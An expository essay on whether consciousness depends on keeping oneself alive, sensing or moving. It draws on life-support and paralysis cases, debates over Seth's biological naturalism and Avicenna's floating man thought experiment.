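# Consciousness under life support, sensory blocking and paralysis, and what the cases show about agency

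## The cases and what they are meant to test

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone tastes salt or dreams of falling, and a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. The wording comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. People who have experiences usually also keep themselves alive, perceive their surroundings, move and direct their own thoughts. These abilities accompany experience so regularly that it is hard to tell from ordinary life which of them experience needs. Philosophers and neuroscientists therefore look for cases in which one of the abilities has failed, or imagine cases in which it is missing.

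The discussion relies mainly on four cases. In the first, machines keep a hospital patient alive by supplying water and food through a drip and a feeding tube, and sometimes by ventilating the lungs. In the second, a person's brain receives no signals from the eyes, ears, skin or inner organs but still controls the muscles. In the third, a person sees and hears normally but cannot move, as in locked-in syndrome, where brainstem damage typically leaves a fully conscious patient able to do little more than blink and move the eyes up and down. The fourth is a living brain with neither input nor output. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) calls such a brain an island of awareness if it is conscious.

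Tube feeding is routine, but Bayne and colleagues know of no patient who has lost every sensory pathway while the motor nerves stayed intact, though late-stage multiple sclerosis and some mitochondrial diseases come close. Whether an isolated brain could be conscious is an open question.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

Thompson and Cosmelli, in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, distinguish state consciousness, which is having a particular experience such as seeing a face, from creature consciousness, which is being a subject of experience at all. To study state consciousness, experimenters may show conscious volunteers a face that they sometimes notice and sometimes miss, then compare brain activity on the two occasions. To study creature consciousness, they compare waking people with people under anaesthesia or in a coma. The four cases concern creature consciousness. A person who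 goes blind loses visual experience but remains a subject, so the sensory case is meant to test whether there would still be a subject if every sense were lost.

Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, describe creature consciousness slightly differently, as a system's capacity for consciousness at all, and treat waking, sleep and coma as states that such a system can be in. By this description, a dreamless sleeper has creature consciousness. For an unresponsive patient, it is therefore worth asking both whether he could have experiences and whether he is having any now.

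Agency is the capacity to pursue goals through what one does, and philosophers disagree about how much that requires. The entry *Agency* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard conception in which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, usually meaning for reasons. It also discusses a much less demanding account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which counts a bacterium as an agent because it regulates its interactions with its surroundings in a way that keeps it alive. The four cases are best served by a definition between these two, which requires goals but allows the agent to pursue them through either bodily or mental activity.

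Agency includes both bodily control, the power to move one's body at will, and mental action, such as directing attention, imagining something on purpose or working out a sum. Galen Strawson doubts that there is much mental action. The worry is that to think a particular thought intentionally, one would first have to intend to think that very thought, which seems absurd. Alfred Mele replies that a person making a decision need only intend to settle the question, not intend the answer in advance. That reply seems sufficient here. A motionless patient who keeps her attention on one voice in a noisy ward is doing something, even if she does not choose her individual thoughts.

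Self-maintenance is everything an organism does to keep itself alive, from finding food to the chemistry of its cells. Barandiaran and colleagues treat it as part of what makes anything an agent. If we distinguish self-maintenance from agency, a case can remove one and leave the other. This happens with real patients, since someone who depends on a drip may spend the afternoon dictating letters.

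Agency also differs from the feeling of agency, the sense that one is doing or controlling something. *The Phenomenology of Agency* (2008) includes in this feeling the experience of a movement, or of a mental event, as one's own action. The psychologist Daniel Wegner collected evidence that the feeling does not always match actual agency, including illusions of control. He concluded that conscious intentions do not cause actions. His critics reply that people can sometimes be wrong about what they did even if their intentions usually cause their actions. The feeling is an experience, so anyone who has it is conscious, but agency without the feeling would leave open whether someone is conscious.

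Paralysis is a loss of bodily control, unconsciousness is an absence of experience, and unresponsiveness is the absence of an outward reaction. An observer at the bedside can see unresponsiveness but has to guess its cause. Luppi, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness*, add connectedness, which means that events in the surroundings influence what the person experiences. A dreamer is usually conscious, disconnected and unresponsive. A surgical patient who is aware during the operation but paralysed by a drug is also conscious and unresponsive, but connected.

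*Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) lists four requirements for responding to a command: the patient has to take in the command, be alert enough to act on it, settle on a movement and have working nerves to carry it out. When a patient does not respond, an observer cannot tell which of these is missing. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers gave 39 healthy men one of two anaesthetics until they stopped responding, then woke them and interviewed them at once. In a second experiment, with 37 participants, they woke men from non-REM sleep and interviewed them. Most of the men had internally generated experiences while they were unresponsive. The interviews would miss any experience the men did not remember, though some reports might describe a dream that began as the man came round.

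The table sets the four cases against the four abilities. Its entries describe the pure form of each case, which actual patients only approach.

| Case | Self-maintenance | Sensing | Bodily control | Mental action | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient on drip and tube | Machines do part of the work | Can be intact | Can be intact | Can be intact | Open |
| Person with no sensory input | Intact | Absent | Intact | Presumably intact | Open |
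| Person who senses but cannot move | Needs help with feeding, often with breathing | Intact | Absent | Presumably intact | Open |
| Living brain with no input or output | Apparatus or a host body does most of the work | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Open |

### The argument the cases share

A single sound case of a creature that has experience but lacks a particular ability is enough to refute the claim that the ability is necessary for experience. A patient who loses both the ability and experience does not prove the claim, because one injury may have destroyed the two independently.

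Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in Perception*, attacks what Susan Hurley called the input-output picture, in which perception runs from world to mind, action runs from mind to world, and thought comes in between. Noë says that if this picture is right, the capacities for perception, action and thought must be separable at least in principle. He denies that they are, and doubts that the separation is even conceivable. Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, says that if Noë is right, stopping the mechanisms of action should leave a person "experientially" blind. Someone who cannot move and still sees looks like a counterexample. Before accepting this or any similar case, we have to ask whether the person really has experiences and really lacks the ability in question.

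The usual evidence of experience is a person's report of it. Sergent and de Vignemont regard the ability to report as the most straightforward benchmark, but note that it does not apply to infants or animals. It also does not help with patients who cannot communicate. After waking, people can describe dreams and the visions that the anaesthetic ketamine produces, and Bayne and colleagues take these accounts, together with brain imaging, as support for inferring that experience was present at the time. A brain that can never rejoin a body will never give a report, so researchers would have to rely on a measure of brain activity that they had first tested on people who can report.

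Nonverbal behaviour can be a misleading guide to consciousness, whether it is present or absent. Azevedo and Andrade (2021) argue in *The Neuroethics of Agency* that an absence of purposeful behaviour is poor evidence of unconsciousness, citing the vegetative state (wakefulness with no behavioural sign of awareness) and locked-in syndrome. They give blindsight as an example of purposeful behaviour that misleads. A patient with damage to the visual cortex says that he sees nothing in front of him, then walks round the obstacles on his way to the doctor's desk. Because he is conscious of much else, the example is evidence against inferring a particular experience from a particular piece of behaviour, but it does not show that a creature could act with no experience at all.

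Most real losses of ability are partial. Locked-in patients usually keep some eye movement. Some patients with Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the peripheral nerves, become completely paralysed and lose much of their sensation, but not all of it. A ventilated patient's cells still carry out their own chemical reactions.

A more awkward possibility is that the patient has lost a different ability from the one the theory names. Prinz reads Noë as claiming that perception engages the mental processes that underwrite our capacity to move. A drug that stops nerves from driving muscles does not affect those processes, which run in the brain. A defender of Noë can fairly say that a patient who cannot move still has what perception was supposed to need. Damage to the brain systems that plan and start movement would be a better test.

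### How much a case proves

A case that passes on both counts may still prove less than it appears to, because "necessary for experience" can mean several things.

Experience may depend on something causally or constitutively. Bayne and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forest fire. Lightning may start the fire, but a burning cigarette could have done the same, so the lightning is a replaceable cause. The fire consists in the burning of the trees, which nothing could replace. Thompson and Cosmelli quote a strict definition from the philosopher Ned Block, who counts as constitutive whatever is "a metaphysically necessary part of a metaphysically sufficient condition of perceptual experience". In other words, a condition is constitutive if it belongs to the smallest set of conditions that would guarantee the experience in any possible situation, and causal if it merely brings that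 set about or keeps it going. Block holds that nothing outside the brain belongs to the set. Thompson and Cosmelli defend an enactive view, on which the basis of creature consciousness is a whole living organism.

One process can strongly influence another without being part of it. Prinz illustrates this with the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes the sound a listener hears. Nobody concludes from this that hearing partly consists in seeing. Likewise, evidence that moving about changes what people see does not establish that seeing partly consists in a readiness to move.

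The distinction matters most when a machine takes over an organ's work. If a patient stays conscious on a ventilator, breathing by one's own effort cannot be constitutive of experience. Such breathing supplies the brain with oxygen, and a ventilator can do this equally well. Oxygen itself may still be causally necessary. An enactive theorist can also say that the machine has become part of the living system on which experience depends, and the patient's survival does not refute that.

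It also matters whether the creature lost the ability or never had it. Nearly every adult patient who lacks an ability once had it, and having had it has lasting effects. People who go blind, for example, keep visual imagery and visual dreams. Such cases can refute the claim that experience requires ongoing sensing or movement, but not the claim that it requires past sensing or movement. Bayne and colleagues raise this point about cerebral organoids, small structures of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. An organoid has never interacted with the outside world, so if consciousness requires a history of such interaction, no organoid of this kind could be conscious, however closely its activity resembled a brain's.

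Finally, a person can have a skill without using it. In the passage that Prinz quotes, Noë says that a perceiver must "be in possession of sensorimotor bodily skill", so somebody sitting still is not a counterexample. Neither, it seems, is a patient paralysed for an hour by a muscle relaxant, since her skill at reaching and turning her head will show again when the drug wears off. Someone who has been paralysed for twenty years is a harder case. Whether she still has the skill, with no nerves to use it, depends on what having a skill means, and a theory has to settle that before her case can test it.

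### Imagined cases and medical ones

Imagined cases avoid many of these difficulties by stipulation. A philosopher can suppose that a subject has lacked exactly one ability since birth, with no surviving nerve fibres that might preserve part of it. Imagined cases can also include subjects unlike any human patient. If everyone who lost a certain ability also lost consciousness, that would establish a regularity in human beings, but asking whether it holds for every possible subject requires thinking about creatures that do not exist.

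The problem is that the philosopher also stipulates the experience. Noë would say that a creature that perceives but has never been able to act is not a coherent possibility, and describing one in detail does not answer him. Thompson and Cosmelli make a related complaint about the brain in a vat, the thought experiment in which a supercomputer feeds a disembodied brain the signals it would normally receive. They argue that because nobody knows the minimal biological requirements for creature consciousness, nobody knows quite what to imagine, such as whether to picture only the neurons or also the supporting glial cells and the immune cells.

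They also object to the method. Hurley calls thought experiments of this type "supervenience thought experiments" because they hold the factors inside some boundary constant, here the brain, and vary everything outside it. This works only if the inside can be unplugged from the outside, and they think the brain and body are too entangled for that. They agree with Hurley that the brain's state might still fix a person's experience even if nobody could unplug the brain to check. Their objection instead undermines the attempt to explain consciousness by the brain alone.

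If a medical case shows a patient who is certainly conscious and certainly lacks some ability, that ability is not necessary for consciousness. Because the case is real, nobody can dispute that it is possible, as they can with an imagined one. It is hard to be certain about both the consciousness and the missing ability, though, and illness seldom removes one ability at a time. Traumatic brain injury often damages movement, sensation and attention together. Bayne and colleagues point out that a patient with such injuries may be conscious and still fail every test of consciousness because she cannot take in what the examiner is asking her to do.

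## Life support and the claim that consciousness requires keeping oneself alive

Life support can take over one task at a time, so it gives cleaner cases than illness usually does. The patient on a drip and a feeding tube is the plainest of them, and his case supports a short argument:

1. The patient does nothing to obtain food or water.
2. The patient is conscious.
3. If someone is conscious without doing a certain thing, then doing it is not necessary for consciousness.
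4. Therefore, acting to obtain food or water is not necessary for consciousness.

Premise 1 holds only if we describe the case carefully. A patient who rings for the nurse when his feeding bag runs low is helping to feed himself. But if nurses change the bags on a schedule and he spends the afternoon listening to a radio play, he does nothing to feed himself during those hours. He does still cough to clear his airway and shift his weight before the mattress damages his skin, so experience might require some life-preserving act. To rule that out, we need a conscious patient who performs no such acts.

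The evidence for premise 2 is that he can tell a visitor what happened in the play. Telling her is an action, but it does not feed him, so it does not conflict with premise 1. His feeding tube is not evidence for or against premise 2, because unconscious patients, including people in a vegetative state, have feeding tubes too.

Premise 3 seems undeniable, but it concerns only what a person must be doing while conscious. The argument therefore doesn't refute a theory that requires a history of feeding oneself, or a surviving capacity to do so. Someone might also object that the nurses are part of how the patient keeps himself alive, since human beings depend on one another's help to live. But this stretches "keeping oneself alive" until it means only "staying alive", and the argument doesn't dispute that consciousness requires being alive.

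### Accounts that tie experience to survival

Several philosophers and scientists hold that experience grows out of an organism's stake in its own survival. The case of a patient fed by a drip helps clarify what they mean, since few people would claim that consciousness requires fetching one's own food.

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the idea its classic form in the 1960s. Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the same matter, an organism lasts only by exchanging its matter with its surroundings, so it exists only as long as it keeps doing something. Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, quotes Jonas's remark that for an organism "to be going is its very existence". Because an organism can fail at this, it has needs, and things around it can be good or bad for it. For this reason, Jonas thought that even the simplest life had some kind of inner side.

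Jonas held that animals differ from plants because their food is at a distance. A plant draws its food from soil it already touches, whereas an animal has to perceive its food, want it and keep wanting it until it gets there. In his account, perception, emotion and movement developed together so that animals could cross that distance.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a more exact idea, autopoiesis, or self-production. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes continually regenerates the system's components and maintains a boundary between the system and its surroundings. A living cell is the standard example. Seth contrasts it with a car factory, which produces cars but not itself.

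Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of the three philosophers whose account of agency covers bacteria, argued that autopoiesis, a system's production of itself, is not enough to explain why anything matters to an organism. A system either produces itself or does not, so autopoiesis alone does not make one state better than another if the system survives in both. He added adaptivity, the capacity of a system to detect that its state is approaching the limits of survival and to change that state before reaching them. For example, a bacterium is adaptive if it swims towards sugar as its supply falls.

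Whether the bacterium also feels anything is a further question, which Evan Thompson, Cosmelli's co-author, takes up in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* He thinks there is a plausible case that all living things feel, but finds a "conceptual and inferential gap" between responding differently to good and bad things and feeling good or bad. He finds the rival case, that only animals feel, inconclusive too.

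Seth's view, biological naturalism, is that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. This goes against the long-standing idea that computation, rather than life, links mind and matter. Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* traces that idea to early work on computing, which seemed to show that a lifeless machine could perform some kinds of thinking.

Seth holds that the brain constantly predicts its incoming signals and uses the errors to correct its predictions, and that what we perceive is its current best guess about what causes those signals. He argues that for signals from inside the body, such as those from the heart, gut and blood, control matters more than accuracy. A prediction can work as a target, such as a certain blood pressure, and the brain can reduce the error by changing the body until the signal matches. He thinks emotions and moods are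 what this regulation feels like. In his view, they feel good or bad and lack the shapes and positions of things we see because they serve to keep the body going, not to find out what is there.

He then applies the argument to single cells. Every neuron keeps itself alive, and its signalling may be part of how it does so. He cites a proposal that neurons fire spontaneously partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up. If so, a cell's upkeep is hard to separate from its contribution to thought.

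Seth draws two claims from this. The modest one is that we can understand human experience only in light of our nature as living organisms. The strong one is that consciousness depends on living material as such. He leans towards the strong claim but says his case may be wrong in its details or altogether.

### Replacing the tasks one at a time

Medicine can take over far more than eating. For most of the functions that keep the body alive, there are patients who have lost that function and can talk about it.

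People whose bowel has failed can receive all their nourishment through a catheter into a large vein. Many run the infusion overnight and go to work in the morning, and some have lived this way for decades. They do not look for, swallow or digest food, and nobody doubts that they are conscious. The case bears on Jonas's account of animals more than on his account of metabolism, because the catheter removes the distance between need and food. If animals had feelings only while crossing that distance, these patients should have lost theirs, but they have not, and many still get hungry. Jonas could answer that the distance explains how feeling first arose in animals, and that a creature equipped to cross it keeps its feelings when someone else supplies the food. That seems to me a correct reading of Jonas, but it also means that no adult patient can test his claim.

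Machines can also take over breathing. Paul Alexander, an American who caught polio in 1952 at the age of six, depended on an iron lung for some seventy years, during which he qualified as a lawyer and wrote a memoir. The actor Christopher Reeve needed a ventilator after a riding accident in 1995 damaged his spinal cord at the top of the neck, and he went on to direct films. Patients on ventilators can feel short of breath when the machine delivers too little air, so the brain still monitors breathing even though it no longer controls it.

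Dialysis filters the blood of people whose kidneys have stopped working, typically in three sessions a week of about four hours, during which they can read or chat. Stan Larkin lived for 555 days with an artificial heart that pumped his blood, much of that time at home with its compressor in a backpack, until a donor heart became available. In heart-lung support, a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood and may also pump it. Patients on it are usually heavily sedated, but some hospitals keep them awake while they wait for a lung transplant, and some of those patients walk about the ward.

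A transplanted heart is an intermediate case. The surgeon cannot reconnect its nerves, so at first it beats at its own pace and speeds up only as adrenaline reaches it through the blood. The brain has lost its direct nerve connection to the heart, but the recipient is as conscious as before.

Hormone regulation can also be replaced. In type 1 diabetes, the patient or a pump worn on the belt adjusts insulin in place of the pancreas. People without a working pituitary gland take cortisol and thyroid hormone as tablets, and have to remember to raise the cortisol dose when they fall ill. Here a conscious decision replaces the gland's regulation. This is nearly the reverse of the drip case, because the patient has to do more to stay alive than a healthy person does.

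These patients show that experience does not require any single organ to regulate itself, at least in someone whose organ once did. They do not show that a person could remain conscious after losing self-regulation in every organ, because each patient keeps whatever the machine does not replace. Some intensive care patients are awake while on a ventilator, dialysis, a feeding line and drugs that maintain blood pressure, all at once, but their brains still receive signals from most of their organs.

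### When the brain loses its hold on the organs

Seth's account is about how the brain regulates the body, so a better test is someone whose organs work but whose brain no longer controls them. Two conditions come close to this.

A complete spinal cord injury high in the neck paralyses the limbs and the breathing muscles. It also cuts the pathway through which the brain tightens blood vessels and controls sweating. Below the injury, the person neither sweats in heat nor shivers in cold, and body temperature can drift with room temperature. A full bladder can trigger a spinal reflex that raises blood pressure dangerously, and the brain's signals to relax the vessels cannot get past the injury. The person is awake throughout and may feel a pounding headache.

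Such a patient also supplies what the drip case lacked, a conscious person who takes no action to stay alive. She cannot cough or turn over, and a ventilator breathes for her. Many people with this injury eat by mouth, because the nerves for swallowing run from the brainstem and bypass the spinal cord, so suppose that a tube feeds this one. She can ask for help, but she does not do so while she listens to the radio. Her experience during that time refutes the general claim that experience requires acting to stay alive.

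It does not refute the claim that experience requires a brain regulating a body. The vagus nerve runs from the brainstem to the heart, lungs and gut without passing through the spinal cord, so the brain can still slow the heart and receive signals from the organs. The pituitary gland also still releases hormones into the blood.

Pure autonomic failure is a rare disease in which the nerves that adjust blood pressure, sweating and the bladder degenerate, mostly outside the brain. Patients' blood pressure drops sharply when they stand up, and they may faint. They regain consciousness when lying down restores blood flow to the brain, and between faints they think and talk normally. The faints show that consciousness depends causally on blood reaching the brain, but it makes no difference to the patient's consciousness whether reflexes or lying down maintain the flow.

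People with pure autonomic failure can still move, though, and they compensate for losing most of the nervous control of their organs by drinking extra water, wearing tight stockings and sitting down when they feel dizzy. People with high spinal injuries lose control of their limbs, but the vagus nerve still connects their brain to their organs, so neither group has lost both means of regulating the body.

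A defender of Seth can also give a reply similar to the one Noë's defenders give about paralysis. Experience may depend on the brain predicting the body's condition and trying to regulate it, whether or not it succeeds. A brain that can no longer control the blood vessels could still do both. This reply is fair, but it gives up the idea that successful regulation is part of the basis of experience.

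The theory suggests that if emotion is the felt side of bodily regulation, losing much of that regulation should dull emotion, even in patients who remain conscious. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal injury himself, interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries at different heights. Those with higher injuries, who had less feeling from the body, reported a greater loss of anger and fear. Later surveys found much smaller losses, and ageing, grief and a new way of life could explain some of the changes Hohmann's men described. The evidence is too mixed to support a firm conclusion about how these injuries affect emotion, and none of it suggests that anyone stopped having experiences.

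### The cells still do their own chemistry

The main reply to the drip case is that the tube delivers the food but the patient metabolises it. His gut absorbs the sugar, and his cells burn it for energy to rebuild their own proteins and membranes. A ventilator and a heart pump likewise bring oxygen to cells that use it for themselves. If self-maintenance means metabolism or autopoiesis, every patient described so far still has it.

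The reply works, and it protects Jonas's claim about metabolism, the autopoietic part of Thompson's view and Seth's strong claim from objections based on any kind of organ support. It gives less support to Thompson and Cosmelli's position that the basis of creature consciousness is a whole living organism. If the ventilator's settings and the nurses' adjustments now keep the patient's body within safe limits, the only self-maintenance he undoubtedly still performs is in his cells. An enactive theorist can count the machines as part of the living system or require only that the cells maintain themselves. Either way, the theory no longer requires an organism to regulate its body unaided.

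Another problem with the reply is that cells go on metabolising in dreamless sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma, so their metabolism cannot explain why a person is conscious at one time and unconscious at another. Defenders can accept this and say that metabolism is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. They would still need to give a reason to think it is necessary.

The obvious way to test whether consciousness depends on metabolism itself is to interrupt the brain's metabolism and see what happens. When blood stops reaching the brain, a person loses consciousness in about ten seconds. The neurons remain alive for some minutes after that, but their signalling, which uses a great deal of energy, has already failed. This fits the metabolic theory, but it fits equally well a theory on which experience depends on signalling alone and metabolism only supplies the energy for it.

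Separating the two theories would require neurons, or substitutes for them, that signalled normally without maintaining themselves. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, imagine a surgeon replacing a part of the brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that does the same information processing. The patient behaves as before and still insists that she is conscious. Someone who thinks that living matter matters for consciousness regardless of what it does has to accept that her experience may have changed or vanished, and no experiment could confirm this, because all the tests ultimately rely on what people report. Klatzmann and Doerig cite a real, smaller-scale case in which researchers implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who then reported seeing simple shapes or flashes. On the view they criticise,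 we could never learn whether he saw them or only said he did.

Klatzmann and Doerig allow that biological naturalism might be true, but object that science cannot test it. Their argument assumes that a chip could do everything the neurons do, which a biological naturalist need not accept. If living tissue can process information in ways that no machine can match, the difference might show in behaviour and become testable. Klatzmann and Doerig ask which capacities autopoiesis makes possible, perhaps regulation of the body or integration across the whole organism, and how gaining or losing those capacities should change what a person experiences.

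One proposal that Seth discusses comes close to meeting this demand. The biochemist Nick Lane suggests that mitochondria, which release energy from food inside cells, produce electrical fields strong enough to influence neurons, and that anaesthetics remove consciousness by disrupting the processes that produce these fields. Researchers can test the claim about anaesthetics. If it were correct, it would show that the fields matter for consciousness in us, but not whether something that isn't alive could produce similar ones.

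The table compares these results. "Refuted for breathing" means that a claim fails if it includes breathing among the requirements for consciousness.

| Task | Substitute | Experience requires acting to stay alive | Experience requires regulating one's own body | Experience requires metabolism or autopoiesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding food | Carers and a feeding tube | Refuted for finding food | Untouched | Untouched |
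| Swallowing and digesting | Infusion into a vein | Refuted for eating | Refuted for digestion | Untouched |
| Breathing | Ventilator | Refuted for breathing | Refuted for breathing | Untouched |
| Filtering the blood | Dialysis | Does not apply | Refuted for the kidneys | Untouched |
| Circulation | Artificial heart, heart-lung support | Does not apply | Refuted for the heart | Untouched |
| Hormone control | Tablets, injections, pumps | Does not apply | Refuted for the hormones replaced | Untouched |
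| Cell chemistry | None | Does not apply | Untested | Untestable at present |

An apparatus that kept a whole brain alive outside the skull would replace more of the body than any of these forms of life support, although Thompson and Cosmelli would regard it as a substitute body. The neurons would still carry out their own metabolism.

### What Seth's critics say is missing

Seth's article, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with replies, questions whether computers could be conscious. Many of the replies defend that possibility, but their main objections concern the step from life to consciousness and apply to people as much as to machines.

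*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, an essay on the exchange, sets out the philosopher Leonard Dung's summary of Seth's argument: only living systems can have a certain feature, consciousness requires that feature, so only living systems can be conscious. Seth offers several candidates for the feature, including autopoiesis and the minimising of prediction error. Dung objects that Seth gives no reason to think that consciousness requires any of them. A long and accurate description of how organisms maintain themselves does not provide one, because organisms also do much that has nothing to do with experience.

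Matthias Michel argues that there is no reason to link consciousness to autopoiesis, and some reason not to. People under general anaesthesia may go on breathing, and people in dreamless sleep regulate their temperature and fight infections. "Biology is full of unconscious goings-on," he writes. Sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, the quantity that Seth uses to connect metabolism with prediction. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea call for a test for exclusivity, which checks whether a proposed feature occurs only with consciousness or with other capacities too. Prediction plausibly occurs throughout the nervous system, and autopoiesis occurs in every organism.

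These examples remove a reason for believing Seth, but they do not refute him. He says outright that some life may not be conscious, and a necessary condition can be present without the thing it is necessary for, as oxygen can be present without fire. If bodily regulation had risen and fallen with consciousness, that would have been some evidence of a link. But unconscious people regulate their bodies very well, and conscious people can leave much of the work to machines. Michel's own examples leave out this second point, which the life-support cases add to his argument.

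Seth declines to say in the article what separates conscious life from the rest, but he does offer a partial answer. He suggests that each conscious experience brings together signals from the body and the surroundings to guide survival, and that simpler forms of life may have no need to do this. A sleeping person's immune system does not do it either. This suggestion is more specific than autopoiesis, and researchers could test it by looking for such integration in conscious and unconscious people. But it describes a kind of information processing, so it gives no reason to insist that the processor be alive.

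Eric Schwitzgebel disputes the claim that only living things are autopoietic. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025) he describes a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge is low, detects its own faults, orders spare parts and installs them. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. It patches its plastic shell and rejects fake parts. He argues that the robot maintains itself and its boundary, and so is autopoietic in a minimal way.

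Schwitzgebel answers the objection that the robot merely receives its parts by post by pointing out that humans also depend on vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and sometimes order them online. The drip patient is an even closer comparison, since everything his body is built from is delivered to him. But his cells assemble thousands of kinds of protein from the amino acids in the bag, while the robot clips a finished leg into place. Schwitzgebel imagines it joining three pieces to make the leg, but that is still much simpler than what a cell does. Schwitzgebel's argument works if autopoiesis is a matter of organisation alone, as he thinks Maturana and Varela may have held, and is weaker if the definition requires a system to make its components from raw materials.

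Seth could also accept the robot. He does not insist on carbon, but says a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense. If the robot really produced itself, he might call it living. He could then keep the claim that only living things are conscious, though "living" would cover some things most people would call machines. Kleiner points out more broadly, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Schwitzgebel, in *Two Flavors of Biological Naturalism* (2026), treats metabolism and self-organisation as candidates for a kind of functional sophistication that computers are supposed to lack, which raises the same question of whether a machine could acquire them.

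Seth returned to the subject in the same journal in 2026 with *The Stuff Matters*. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which Seth co-wrote, identifies the central challenge for such theories as determining whether self-maintenance and bodily regulation are necessary for consciousness or merely part of how it happened to evolve. The human cases cannot settle this, because every patient's capacity for consciousness evolved that way.

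Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, shares Seth's conclusion but rejects his argument for it. He argues that action does not exist to make an animal's sensations predictable or to keep its body steady. A male funnel-web spider can live for years in his den, ambushing whatever passes, and maintain his body well there. To mate, he has to leave and face dangers he cannot foresee, and natural selection favours the males that do. A coral releases its eggs and sperm into the sea, and whether it timed the release well makes no difference to anything it later senses.

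If Godfrey-Smith is right, a biological account of experience could start from what animals try to do, with survival as one aim among several. That account would fit the patient on the drip, who still wants to know how the play ends even though nurses are keeping him alive.

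## Blocking the senses

The patient on the drip follows the play by ear. If we blocked his hearing, sight and touch, he would lose the play, but he might still have experiences. No patient on record has lost all the senses and nothing else, so the evidence comes from partial losses, from states in which the brain is cut off from its surroundings for a few hours, and from a thought experiment almost a thousand years old.

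### The floating man

Avicenna (Ibn Sina), a Persian physician and philosopher, described the floating man, or flying man, in an eleventh-century work on the soul. As Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, translate the passage, it has six steps:

1. Imagine that you come into existence all at once, as a complete and healthy human being.
2. A veil keeps you from seeing anything outside yourself.
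3. You hover in air or in a void, and no current presses on your skin.
4. Your limbs stay apart, so that none of them touches another.
5. You consider whether you exist. You have no doubt that you do, although you do not affirm that you have limbs, a heart or a brain, or that anything outside you exists.
6. What you affirm is distinct from what you do not affirm. You are therefore distinct from your body.

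Step 6 moves from awareness, the subject of step 5, to what the soul is, which was Avicenna's real subject. Aristotle had defined the soul as the "perfection" of a living body, roughly what makes the body alive. Avicenna thought this definition gave only the soul's relation to a body, much as calling something a mover tells us that it moves something else but not what it is. Adamson and Benevich read the floating man as showing only that a relation to a body is not part of the soul's essence. Kaukua (2020), in *The Flying and the Masked Man, One More Time*, thinks that Avicenna was content with Aristotle's definition and wanted to show that the thing that serves as a human soul exists independently of the body. The dispute continues partly because *dhāt*, the Arabic word for what the man affirms, can mean either "self" or "essence".

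To find out what experience depends on, we need only the weaker claim in step 5, that someone can be aware of himself while sensing nothing. A person could accept this claim and still think the self is a living brain.

Even the weaker claim covers less than it seems to. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, points out that the man's eyes are only covered and his limbs could still feel each other, so he has senses that he is not using. Steps 2 to 4 also don't stop him from feeling where his arms are, or his chest rising and his heart beating. Avicenna only stipulates that the man affirms nothing about them. To remove all sensation, we would also have to block the nerves from his muscles and organs.

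### What the argument proves

Some people deny step 5. Kaukua says that teachers who present the case to undergraduates will know the reply that the man could not be aware of anything. Islamic theologians of Avicenna's time held that we are never aware of ourselves without being somehow aware of our bodies. The historian Michael Marmura complained that Avicenna assumes the self-awareness he ought to establish. Adamson and Benevich answer that self-awareness is a premise of the argument and that the conclusion concerns the soul. Their answer clears Avicenna of arguing in a circle, but it doesn't show whether self-awareness survives the loss of sensation, because it takes step 5 for granted.

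Avicenna does not argue for step 5 in this passage. He believed that people are always aware of themselves, even when asleep, though they seldom attend to it. He called the case a *tanbīh*, a pointer or reminder, for readers who could notice the truth themselves. Adamson, in *Me and Avicenna on Philosophy Bites*, agrees that it probably won't do much to persuade a reader who does not share the intuition. A commenter on the same page objects that the man begins with a fully developed adult mind and might even have false memories of sensing things. This is a good objection because the man has the kind of brain that other people develop by growing up among sights and sounds, so he shows at most that such a brain can temporarily do without sensory input.

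Step 6 has a different problem, the masked man fallacy. A Roman could be sure that Cicero existed and have no opinion about whether Tully did, although they were the same person. Likewise, the man could affirm that he exists without affirming that his brain does, even if he is his brain.

Adamson and Benevich defend Avicenna by appealing to Avicenna's test for essential features, which make a thing what it is. A feature is essential if and only if nobody can grasp the thing without grasping the feature. We can understand triangles without thinking of their sides as equal, so equal sides are not essential to triangles. But anyone who understands triangles and considers the matter will see that they must have three sides. The floating man grasps his soul without grasping a body, so by this test a body is not essential to it. Kaukua objects that the man knows only that he exists, which is not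 the same as knowing what he is. In his view, Avicenna can avoid the fallacy only by relying on a separate proof that a human being is an intellect, a thing that knows itself as it really is. A materialist will reject that proof and so have no reason to accept step 6.

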